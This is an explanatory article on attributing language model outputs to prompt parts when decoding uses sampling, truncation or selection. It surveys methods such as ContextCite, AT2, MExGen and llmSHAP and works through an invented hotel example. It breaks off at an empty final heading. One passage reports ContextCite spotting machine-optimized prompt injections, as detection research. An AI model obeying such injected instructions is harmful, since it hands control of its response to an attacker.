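# Explaining language model outputs chosen by sampling, search or selection

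## How a language model's output is chosen, and what it means to explain it

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. A separate program, the decoding procedure, uses these probabilities to produce the words a user reads. It may draw words at random, search for a highly probable text, or generate many candidate answers and return one of them. Attribution research, a part of interpretability research, aims to identify which parts of an input were responsible for an output. Most attribution methods work on the network's probabilities and ignore the decoding procedure. This omission matters little when the procedure has little effect on the output, but when the procedure generates sixty-four answers and discards sixty-three, an explanation of the probabilities can miss most of how the answer was chosen.

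### From text to probabilities

Models handle text as tokens: words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. One run of the network over the text so far is a forward pass. It yields one real number for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers call these numbers logits. A higher logit means a more probable next token, but logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A function called the softmax converts them into probabilities:

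$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to 1. Adding the same constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

The decoding procedure then picks a token and appends it, and the next forward pass runs on the longer text. The probability of a complete text $y$ of $n$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

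$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The model probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 has a model probability of 0.2. Such products shrink quickly with length, so researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

The product rule makes a distribution over texts manageable. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) calculates that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{470}$ texts of a hundred tokens, too many to list with their probabilities. But anyone with access to the network can compute the probability of one given text with little computation. Writing a hundred tokens takes a hundred forward passes, because each pass needs the token chosen before it. A text that already exists needs only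 one pass, which gives the probabilities at every position together. This is a large part of the appeal of taking the finished text as given in attribution methods.

### From probabilities to a text

In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) needed to separate the network from the decoding procedure to address whether, under copyright law, a model contains the books it can reproduce. On their account, training fixes a probability distribution over texts, and the decoding procedure determines which text appears on a given run. After "Harry", the same unchanged model may continue with "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another.

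The simplest procedures pick one token at a time. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Plain sampling draws a token at random, with exactly the probabilities that the softmax gives. Aboulalaâ pictures the draw as a dart thrown at a line of length 1, where each token has a segment as long as its probability. The next token is the one whose segment the dart hits.

In a long text, plain sampling is likely to pick an implausible token at some point, and everything written afterwards builds on that mistake. If the implausible tokens together hold 3 percent of the probability at each step, a sample of 500 tokens will almost certainly include at least one. Three common adjustments reduce this risk. Temperature divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. Values below 1 favour the tokens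 that were already probable, values above 1 make the probabilities more even, and as $T$ approaches 0 the method becomes greedy decoding. Top-k truncation keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Top-p truncation, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so the set grows when the probability is spread over many tokens and shrinks when it is concentrated on a few.

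Take a model that, after "The dog barked at the", gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, "moon" 0.3 and "chair" 0.1, with nothing left for other words. The chance that each word actually appears depends on the rule:

| Rule | "cat" | "moon" | "chair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
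| Temperature 0.6, then top-p with p = 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0 |

The last row uses the settings that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports for its open-weight models, according to Aboulalaâ.

Other procedures compare several texts before returning one. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, extends each by one token, keeps the best results and repeats. It suits machine translation, where the input largely determines the output, but by 2026 it had disappeared from conversational systems, where it tends to produce bland and repetitive text. In best-of-n sampling, the language model (the generator) writes $n$ complete candidates and a selector returns the one it scores highest. The selector is often a reward model, a network trained to score responses for quality. Reranking applies the same selection step to any list of candidates, including those left by a beam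 search. In majority voting, the system samples many answers to a question and returns the most common one, without scoring them.

### Model probability and output probability

The first row of the table gives the model's own probabilities, and the other rows give the probability that a word appears after a procedure has acted on those probabilities. The same distinction applies to whole texts. A text's output probability is the probability that the entire procedure, including any search or selection, returns it.

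Under plain sampling at temperature 1, the probability of outputting a text equals the model's probability for that text. The procedure draws each token with the probability the model gives it after the preceding tokens, and the product of these probabilities is the model's probability for the whole text. Aboulalaâ calls this the only rule that yields an exact draw from the model. Any rule that changes a token's probability at a point the text can reach also changes the probability of some complete text. The exceptions to Aboulalaâ's claim are trivial, such as a model that is certain of every token, or a selector that picks among sampled candidates without regard to their content.

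A text's model probability and its output probability can differ greatly. Suppose the most probable token has probability 0.45 at each of ten steps. Greedy decoding then returns a text with a model probability of $0.45^{10}$, about 1 in 2,900, and an output probability of 1. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) accounts for this difference by treating every token-level rule as a choice of a new distribution over tokens; greedy decoding is the extreme case in which one token receives all the probability. When a selector chooses among finished texts, a text's output probability also depends on which other candidates were likely to be generated and how the selector would have ranked them.

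How much the decoding procedure matters depends on the text. Lemley and Cooper report that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, produced a near-exact copy of the first Harry Potter book under deterministic decoding, from a prompt of a few words. At each step, the next word of the book was so much more probable than any alternative that the decoding rule made little difference. The same method failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. The model spread its probability over many plausible continuations of that text, and in such cases the decoding rule strongly affects the output.

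Outsiders can seldom work out the output probability for commercial systems. According to Aboulalaâ, the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose the decoding settings of those products, and users cannot change the settings of several recent models through the programming interface. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that since October 2026, a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets temperature, top-p or top-k can return an error. Deployed products may also rework the prompt or filter the output, as Lemley and Cooper point out, and these steps are as much a part of the procedure as sampling is. Even greedy decoding can give varying results in practice, because numerical precision and other details of hardware and software can change which token ranks highest. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes this variation from the randomness designers add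 deliberately, because it persists at temperature 0.

### What an attribution explains

An attribution gives each part of the input a score that measures how much that part contributed to some number. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) describes how these methods were developed for classifiers, which read an input and compute a score for a class. The method divides the credit for that score among the parts of the input. A language model returns text, so someone must first choose a number to represent the text, called the attribution target. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the logits of single tokens, the probability of the whole sequence and the correctness of the answer as possible targets, and warns that the choice matters.

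The simplest method is to leave out one part of the input, recompute the target and take the difference. If the target is the log-probability of the answer, a sentence whose removal lowers the answer's probability from 0.3 to 0.1 scores $\log 3$, or about 1.1. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) defines a score of this kind, a log ratio of the answer's probability with and without the information in one prompt token. The sampling strategy produces the answer being analysed but does not appear in the formula. Common tests of such scores also leave out how the output was chosen. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes one that removes the highest-ranked pieces of context and measures how far the likelihood of the response falls. A method could get a perfect result on this test without capturing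 any of a selector's effect.

There is a good case for using model probability as the target. It is exact, takes little compute, and describes the network itself, so it suits someone who wants to know whether the network uses a sentence. But a user who asks "why did I get this answer?" is asking about the whole procedure, so output probability is the more natural target for that question.

### Two causal questions

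If a user deletes a sentence from a prompt, runs the system again and gets a different answer, the deletion may have caused the change, or the second run may have drawn different random numbers. The user cannot tell which from one rerun. These two possibilities correspond to two questions that are easy to confuse.

One question is how deleting the sentence changes the probability of each possible answer. Running the model many times with and without the sentence will answer this, as will comparing the probabilities directly where those are available. The other question is what a particular run would have returned if the sentence had been absent and all the run's randomness had stayed the same. The answer to this question is a counterfactual. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) stresses that the two questions differ in kind, following the computer scientist Judea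 Pearl, whose hierarchy of causal questions puts interventions and counterfactuals on separate levels.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a model output that gives blue as the model's favorite color and adds that blue is the color of the sea. When "blue" is changed to "purple" and the model continues with fresh randomness, the new text thanks the user and asks the question back. The new random draw caused this change of subject, since rerunning the continuation with "blue" left in place also produces thanks and a question. With the original randomness, the purple version continues "It is the color of lavender", which keeps the form of the first answer and changes only what the new color requires.

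An edit to the prompt can change the model's distribution without changing the word chosen on a particular run. Suppose the sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses "cat" if the number is below 0.6, and an edit lowers that threshold to 0.5. The edit lowers the probability of "cat" by ten percentage points, which fully answers the question about the distribution. Its effect on a particular run depends on the number drawn. If the number was 0.3, the sampler still chooses "cat", but if it was 0.55, the edit changes the word. When a procedure compares several candidates, the counterfactual has to reuse the random numbers drawn for all of them, including the candidates the user never saw.

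### The hotel example

An invented example combines these distinctions. A user asks for a hotel recommendation, and the prompt contains two further sentences. Sentence A is "Hotel X is near the station," and sentence B is "Keep the answer brief." One token of the answer names the hotel, either X or Y. The rest of the answer is almost certain given that token, so the model's probability for each answer is almost equal to its probability for the hotel token.

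With the full prompt, the generator gives X a probability of 0.2 and Y a probability of 0.8. Without A, the probability of X falls to 0.1. Without B, it stays at 0.2. The system samples several answers and passes them to a selector, which also reads the prompt. When B is present, the selector ranks the X answer above the Y answer, perhaps because the X answer is shorter. Without B, it ranks the Y answer higher.

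| Prompt | Probability of X | Probability of Y | Selector's choice between X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.2 | 0.8 | X |
| Without A (station) | 0.1 | 0.9 | X |
| Without B (brevity) | 0.2 | 0.8 | Y |

The user receives answer X. Sentence A affects only the generator's probabilities, where it doubles the chance of X. Sentence B affects only the selector's ranking, which it determines. Which sentence explains why the user received X?

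## Attributing a finished text to its input

Most attribution methods would credit the recommendation of hotel X to sentence A and not to sentence B, because they treat the answer as a fixed text. They run the prompt and the finished answer back through the network and measure how the probability of each answer token depends on each part of the prompt.

### The log-probability of a fixed text

For a prompt $x$ and a finished answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, the usual attribution target is

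$$L(x) = \log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This method keeps the answer fixed and varies the prompt. Suppose a two-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, so its log probability is $L = \ln(0.5 \times 0.4) = -1.61$. If deleting a sentence from the prompt lowers the second probability to 0.1, $L$ falls to $\ln 0.05 = -3.00$, and the sentence gets a score of 1.39, the drop in $L$. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) used $L$ as the target for more than 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions and 428,000 explanations that models gave for those answers.

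To attribute one sentence of a long answer, researchers sum over only that sentence's tokens and hold the earlier part of the answer fixed as context. The attribution therefore leaves out any indirect effect the prompt had on the sentence by shaping that earlier text.

*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early Python library for this kind of analysis, built to bring methods for classifiers to models that write text. The library first lets the model generate an answer, then goes through it token by token and scores how much every input token, and optionally every earlier output token, affects each new one. The result is a table of scores, whereas a classifier would need only a list. Users can also supply their own text, which the library attributes in the same way without generating anything. Sarti and colleagues mention complicated decoding strategies as one difference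 between text generation and classification. But for a given text, the library's scores don't depend on how the text was produced or whether the model wrote it.

### Dividing the credit

A network represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. Gradient methods calculate the rate at which $L$ changes when any of these numbers moves slightly. A simple gradient score for a token adds up the sizes of its rates. One backward pass, a computation that runs through the network in reverse, gives the rates for all tokens. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes to the embeddings, but a user usually wants to know what would happen if a whole sentence were removed. Integrated gradients refines the method by averaging the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Admoni and colleagues took 25 steps along this path for each text.

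Leave-one-out is a direct way to answer the user's question. It removes one part of the prompt at a time and gives part $i$ the score $L(x) - L(x_{-i})$, where $x_{-i}$ is the prompt without that part. This requires one forward pass per part, and the scores can be badly wrong when the prompt repeats information. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and $L$ is −1 if the prompt contains at least one of them and −3 if it contains neither. Deleting either sentence alone leaves $L$ at −1, so both score 0, although deleting both would lower $L$ by 2.

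The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a coalition among its members, avoids this problem. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ parts of the prompt, and let $v(S)$ be the log-probability of the answer when the prompt contains only the parts in $S$. The score of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

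The bracket is what part $i$ adds to a prompt that already contains $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$. The formula averages the contribution of part $i$ over every order of adding the parts to the prompt. Each of the two duplicate sentences adds 2 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so each scores 1. The scores add up to the difference in $v$ between the full prompt and the empty one, provided that $v$ is a definite number and not the result of a random draw. Computing the scores this way is impractical for long inputs, since twenty parts already allow more than a million different prompts.

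It takes less computation to try a small random selection of these prompts and fit a simple formula to the results. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this for documents supplied to a model along with a question. It makes shortened contexts by keeping or dropping each sentence with equal chance, and computes the probability $p$ of the original answer under each one. It then fits a linear surrogate model that predicts $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ from which sentences are present. Each sentence's weight in this model is its attribution score. The fitting method, the lasso, sets weak weights to exactly zero, which suits the problem because only a few sentences usually matter to any one statement. In one example, the question was about the weather in Antarctica and the context had 98 sentences, and 32 shortened contexts were enough. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer's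 probability, and the effect of deleting both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

ContextCite has to fit a new surrogate for every answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, removed that cost with a method called AT2, which learns once how to read a model's own attention weights. Language models move information between tokens through attention heads, small components that each give every earlier token a weight when the network processes a new one. Averaging these weights over all heads is an old shortcut to attribution, and it works for some models but fails for others. AT2 instead gives each head its own coefficient:

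$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i)$$

Here $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention from head $h$ in layer $\ell$ to part $i$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Training adjusts the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ until the scores predict how random deletions change the answer's probability. With 2,000 examples and 32 deletions for each, training takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. Afterwards, attributing a new answer takes less than half the time of one forward pass.

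### When only text comes back

Except for reading attention weights, these methods need the probability of a given text, which many commercial interfaces do not provide. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with MExGen, a framework that uses scalarizers, functions that turn a model's output into a single number. If probabilities are available, the scalarizer is the average log-probability per token of the original answer, which is $L$ divided by the answer's length. If only text is available, the model generates a new answer to each shortened prompt, and the scalarizer measures how similar the new answer is to the original. One measure, BERTScore, matches the words of the two texts by their embeddings. Another uses a second language model to compute the probability of the original answer given the new one.

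The choice of scalarizer affects which parts of the input look important. For summaries by DistilBART, a small summarization model, the rankings of input parts based on BERTScore and on log-probability had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For a question-answering model, Flan-T5-Large, and a different attribution algorithm, the correlation was 0.47.

Text-only scalarizers also make the scores depend on the decoding procedure, because the model has to write something new for each shortened prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used greedy decoding in their tests, which largely removes chance from the comparison. With random sampling, two answers to the same prompt would differ, and some of that difference would affect the scores.

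MExGen reduces the number of runs by scoring whole sentences first, splitting the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, and scoring the resulting mixture again. For an article of 40 sentences with 20 words each, leave-one-out on every word would need 800 shortened prompts. Scoring the sentences takes 40, and splitting only the top sentence leaves 39 sentences and 20 words to score, for a total of 99. However, two sentences that duplicate each other can both score low in the first round under leave-one-out, and MExGen then never splits them.

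The framework also includes versions of two methods described above that need less computation. C-LIME fits a linear surrogate but drops only two or three units at a time to stay close to the real prompt, whereas ContextCite drops about half of the context on average. L-SHAP approximates the Shapley value by varying only a unit and its near neighbours, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the input.

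### Testing by deletion

Researchers usually test such scores by deleting the top-ranked parts. For the $k$ highest-ranked, the top-k drop is

$$\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x \text{ without the top } k \text{ parts})$$

A larger top-k drop means the method found parts that the answer's probability depends on more heavily. A second test, the linear datamodeling score, deletes random sets of parts, predicts each result by adding up the scores of the remaining parts, and computes the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities. This tests all the scores, including the lower ones that the top-k drop leaves out.

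Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on AT2. They used two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, on news summaries and three question-answering datasets, with 400 examples from each. In a further test, they looked for the parts of a reasoning model's chain of thought that its final answer depended on. AT2 beat gradients and plain averages of attention throughout, and it performed about as well as ContextCite's approach did when that used a large number of deletions per answer. Coefficients from a general dataset gave similar results to coefficients from the task at hand. The researchers also used AT2 to cut a set of passages down to the most important ones before the model answered again, and the answers improved.

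To test MExGen, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted units in order of importance until a fifth of the tokens were gone, and computed the area under the curve of the resulting damage. They mainly compared it with PartitionSHAP, an existing Shapley-based tool that splits the input into spans of tokens. The table shows results for four of their eight combinations of model and task. Higher is better, but only figures in the same row are comparable.

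| Model and task | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART, one-sentence news summaries | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, longer news summaries | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Flan-UL2, longer news summaries | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, questions about a paragraph | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

PartitionSHAP did best only in the Flan-UL2 comparison in the third row. Leave-one-out, the simplest method, came close to the more elaborate ones in every comparison, which suggests that duplicated information was not a major problem in these datasets. The researchers also asked models to rank the parts of the input themselves, and MExGen did better than these self-explanations. For Granite-3.3-8B on one-sentence summaries, with log-probability as the target, MExGen scored about twice as high (18.9 against 9.5). For the much larger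 DeepSeek-V3 on longer summaries, the difference was small (14.1 against 13.5).

These results are good evidence that the top-ranked parts affect the target number. They are weaker evidence about anything else, partly because the tests closely resemble the methods. Leave-one-out always gets the largest possible top-1 drop because the test repeats its calculation. AT2 is both trained and evaluated on random deletions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that a scalarizer generally did best when the test used the same scalarizer, so a good result partly reflects using the same target for the explanation and the test. Deletion tests of this kind cannot show that the target was the right one to explain.

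Deletion also creates unusual prompts. Removing the sentence that introduces a person, when the next one begins with "She", may lower the probability of the answer because the passage no longer makes sense. "Deletion" also means different things in different methods. ContextCite removes the words and joins up the rest, while AT2 leaves the text in place and blocks the network's attention to it.

A high score also does not mean that a sentence supports the answer. A model that misreads a sentence and states something false has still used that sentence, and a good attribution will give it a high score. In their work on ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this distinction to check answers. They gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sentences and asked it whether its own answer followed from them. This separated right answers from wrong ones better than showing the model the entire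 context.

Methods can disagree even when they share a target. Admoni and colleagues used attributions to rank five explanations of an answer by how much each relied on the same input words as the answer. Rankings based on integrated gradients and on LIME, a surrogate method similar to ContextCite's, had the same explanation in first place only about 20 percent of the time, the rate expected by chance.

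Human judgment does not settle such disagreements, because people see the highlighted text and not the computation, so they cannot establish which input changed the output. When 88 machine-learning practitioners compared MExGen explanations, 57 percent thought the ones based on BERTScore were more faithful, and 35 percent chose the ones based on log-probability. They also favoured C-LIME over L-SHAP, although the two scored almost the same in the deletion tests. In a separate user study, *CafGa* (Boyle et al., 2025) let users choose how to divide up the input, and participants found the resulting explanations more useful than those of MExGen or PartitionSHAP. Studies like these can help designers present attributions well.

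### Where the decoding procedure disappears

For answer X in the hotel example, leave-one-out gives sentence A (the station) and sentence B (brevity) these scores:

$$\text{score}(A) = \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} = 0.69, \qquad \text{score}(B) = \ln\frac{0.2}{0.2} = 0$$

If B also has no effect when A is absent, the Shapley values are the same. On ContextCite's scale, A would score about 0.81 before any shrinkage by the lasso, and B would still score 0, even though B made the selector prefer X to Y. A deletion test would confirm these scores, because removing A lowers the log-probability by exactly the predicted amount and removing B leaves it unchanged.

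These calculations are correct. Their target contains the prompt, the answer and the network's probabilities but no term for the decoding procedure, so answer X would get the same scores whether it was a single random sample, the result of a beam search or the one selected from a hundred candidates. For example, the formal description of AT2 assumes that the model samples its text at random, but the experiments used greedy decoding with the same formulas.

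Even ordinary sampling settings can make the score differ from the actual effect on the output. Admoni and colleagues sampled their explanations at temperature 0.7 with top-p at 0.9, but their target uses the unadjusted probabilities. Suppose the hotel system drew a single answer with these settings and had no selector. With the full prompt, the temperature lowers the probability of X from 0.2 to 0.12, and top-p keeps both hotels. Without sentence A, the temperature raises the probability of Y to 0.96. Y alone then exceeds the 0.9 threshold, so top-p removes X. Deleting the sentence therefore makes X impossible, but under the standard score its probability only halves.

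Under greedy decoding, an input sentence can receive a positive attribution score even though deleting it does not change the output. If the deletion lowers the probability of the top token from 0.9 to 0.6, the sentence scores $\ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41$, but greedy decoding still selects that token because it is still the most probable one.

In its defence, the standard recipe addresses a well-posed question about the network, and the answer does not depend on chance in a particular run. It is also useful for finding prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to take over the model's response. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on one type of machine-optimized attack against Llama-3-8B, the injected text had the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks. The method was also informative in another test, where Phi-3-mini refused to summarize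 an article about a New York lake both with and without the injected text. ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, not to the injection.

The defence is stronger under plain sampling at temperature 1, where a text's model probability is also its output probability. Leave-one-out then measures exactly how deleting part of the input changes the chance that the user receives this answer. When some other rule comes between the probabilities and the output, the defence no longer supports reading the scores as an explanation of why the system returned this text rather than another.

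Attributing a comparison between two answers still misses the effect of input that acts only on the selector. Inseq can attribute the difference between the probabilities of two alternatives, which suits the question "why X and not Y?" In the hotel example, that difference is −0.6 with the full prompt, −0.8 without A and −0.6 without B. Sentence B still scores 0, because both probabilities come from the generator and B affects only the selector. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a related limit of AT2. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its attention probably goes to the words that matter for both, whichever it then produces.

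A researcher could detect the effect of B with a text-only scalarizer by applying it to the complete hotel system, including the selector. If both hotels are among the candidates on every run, deleting B changes the returned answer from X to Y, so B gets a positive score. Deleting A leaves the answer at X, so A scores 0, and the standard result is reversed. But the system draws new candidates on each run, so X may be missing after A is deleted. From a single comparison, the researcher cannot tell whether this happened by chance or because deleting A halved the probability that the generator writes X.

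## Attribution when the output is a random draw

One way to remove chance from the hotel comparison is to explain the existing answer instead of generating new ones. However, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) pointed out in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* that attribution methods compute a definite explanation only for a given token, and a new random seed can produce a different token with an entirely different explanation. They suggested explaining the probabilities of all the likely tokens instead of the one the sampler drew.

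The right choice depends on who is asking. A traveller who booked hotel X on the system's advice wants to know about that answer, so it is appropriate to attribute the fixed text or replay the run with the same random numbers. The owner of hotel Y, who suspects that the system steers customers away, needs to know how often it recommends each hotel and which parts of the prompt change that frequency, and she can learn almost nothing about either from a single answer.

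### Temperature and truncation

Explaining the distribution means explaining the one that users actually sample from, which depends on the decoding settings. Treat the hotel choice as a single token, drawn once with no selector. If the model gives X a probability of $p$, then at temperature $T$ the system outputs X with probability

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

Sentence A, about the station, raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2. Its effect on the output is different at each temperature:

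| Temperature | Chance of X, full prompt | Chance of X without A | Difference | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.012 | 0.047 | 1.57 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grows without limit |

The network computes the same logits in every row. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 roughly halves A's effect when measured as a difference in probability, but more than doubles it when measured as a log ratio. At a temperature of 0.1, A makes X over 3,000 times more likely, yet only about one user in a million would receive X even with A in the prompt. The difference in probability is the more useful measure for the hotel owner.

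A low temperature can also magnify an effect. Suppose that deleting some other sentence lowers the model's probability of X from 0.55 to 0.45. The difference is 0.10 at temperature 1 and 0.20 at temperature 0.5. Under greedy decoding it is 1, because the deletion changes which hotel is more probable. Setting the temperature to 0 to remove noise therefore changes the quantity being measured. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a warning by Miller about the same problem in model evaluation. In Miller's example of a true/false test with one-token answers, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

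Top-p truncation makes effects jump. At temperature 1, the effect of A depends on the threshold:

- At 0.95, both hotels survive truncation with or without A, and the effect is 0.10.
- At 0.85, X survives with the full prompt, because Y's probability of 0.8 falls short of the threshold. Without A, Y reaches 0.9 and X drops out. The effect is 0.20.
- At 0.75, Y alone is enough in both cases, so X never appears and the effect is 0.

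The jump occurs because top-p either keeps a token or removes it. With a threshold of 0.85, the chance of X falls from 0.15 to 0 when Y's probability rises to 0.85. A gradient calculated just before that point does not reflect the drop. Top-k has a similar discontinuity when an edit swaps the ranks of the last token kept and the first one removed.

### Shapley values from random answers

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) analyzes what happens to the Shapley value when the model writes a new answer for each shortened prompt. The Shapley value of a part of the prompt is its average contribution over all orders of adding the parts. The paper replaces the fixed value $v(S)$ of a set of parts $S$ with $h(S)$, which is computed by prompting the model with only those parts, turning the answer into a number, and averaging if there are several answers. Calling $h(S)$ twice can give different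 results.

This breaks the property known as efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the full prompt and the empty one. With two parts, the scores are

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12[h(A) - h(\emptyset)] + \tfrac12[h(AB) - h(B)]$$
$$\phi_B = \tfrac12[h(B) - h(\emptyset)] + \tfrac12[h(AB) - h(A)]$$

Adding the two scores should cancel $h(A)$ and $h(B)$, since each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. But if the model generates a new answer for each call, the two occurrences of $h(A)$ are different draws. Suppose $h(\emptyset)=0.2$, $h(B)=0.4$ and $h(AB)=1$ on every call, while $h(A)$ is 0.7 the first time and 0.5 the second. The scores are then 0.55 and 0.35, which add up to 0.9, although the difference to divide, $h(AB)-h(\emptyset)$, is only 0.8. Averaging more answers per call reduces the expected size of this error but doesn't guarantee that it disappears.

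Naudot and colleagues fix this with a cache that stores the first result for each set of parts and reuses it whenever the formula needs that set again. This makes $h$ a fixed function, so the original proofs apply. It also reduces the number of calls, from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten parts. They compared the versions with and without the cache with two methods that need less computation, leave-one-out and a sliding window. The sliding-window method calculates Shapley values within each small group of neighbouring parts, keeping everything outside the group in the prompt, then averages each part's values over the groups that contain it.

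| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry: parts with equal contributions score the same | Null player: a part that never changes the value scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new answer each time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley with cache | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

The guarantees in the last two columns are weaker than they seem. They apply only when the observed results meet the condition, as Naudot and colleagues make clear. A sentence with no influence on the model's probabilities will still usually appear to change $h$, because the answers with and without it are separate random draws. Both versions of the Shapley method then give the sentence a nonzero score without violating the null-player property.

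Naudot and colleagues used a public dataset of diseases and symptoms. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the likely condition, and the methods scored each symptom separately. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered at temperature 0.2. The value of a set of symptoms was the similarity between the answer to that set and the answer to the full list, which a second model measured by comparing embeddings of the two texts. As the number of symptoms varied, cached Shapley values agreed most consistently with the uncached values used as the reference, followed by a sliding window of three symptoms and then leave-one-out. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for both Shapley versions and roughly linearly for the other two methods.

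These results support using the methods that need less compute as approximations, but they provide little evidence of how well any method handles randomness. The reference scores are random, and a temperature of 0.2 leaves little variation between answers. The method also compares all the other answers with the answer to the full list, which is itself a random draw.

Scores computed from cached values explain only one set of draws. In the two-part example, storing $h(A)=0.7$ gives scores of 0.55 and 0.25, while storing 0.5 gives 0.45 and 0.35. Both pairs add up to 0.8, so the total doesn't reveal that the scores depend on chance. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that caching can make the model look "less stochastic" than it is in use. A simple check is to empty the cache, repeat the whole calculation and see whether the ranking stays the same.

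Even when the answers agree in substance, differences in wording can distort the scores. *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit among the sources behind an AI search answer, reports that a judge model gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 over ten runs to two answers that mean the same to a human reader, though it scored identical text consistently. MaxShapley avoids the problem by splitting the displayed answer into key points and rating how well each source supports each point. The scores are more stable because the text is fixed, but they no longer describe what the system would have written without a source.

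### Comparing distributions

A direct way to study the distribution is to sample many answers to both the original prompt and the edited one. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) turns this into a statistical test. The test measures how similar the answers to the original prompt are to one another, which shows the normal variation, and how similar those answers are to the answers from the edited prompt. If the two sets of similarities differ by more than random reshuffling would produce, the edit probably had an effect.

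The test can miss large effects. Suppose the original prompt yields X and Y equally often, the edited prompt always yields Y, and the wording of each answer never varies. Two original answers agree half the time, and so do an original and an edited answer. The two sets of similarities look the same, although the edit has eliminated X. A later paper by the same researchers, *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025), presents a method that avoids this by also comparing the edited answers with one another. The method swaps each prompt token for others with similar embeddings and scores the original token by how far the answers shift. The resulting token rankings differed greatly between seven models, with a correlation of only 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since the correlation between these two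 models fluctuated with few samples and settled only as the number grew.

A real shift in the distribution may also have little to do with the meaning of the edit. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that models can react to any change in a prompt, including a harmless rewording. It proposes making harmless edits as well and testing whether the edit of interest has a larger effect.

### How many runs it takes

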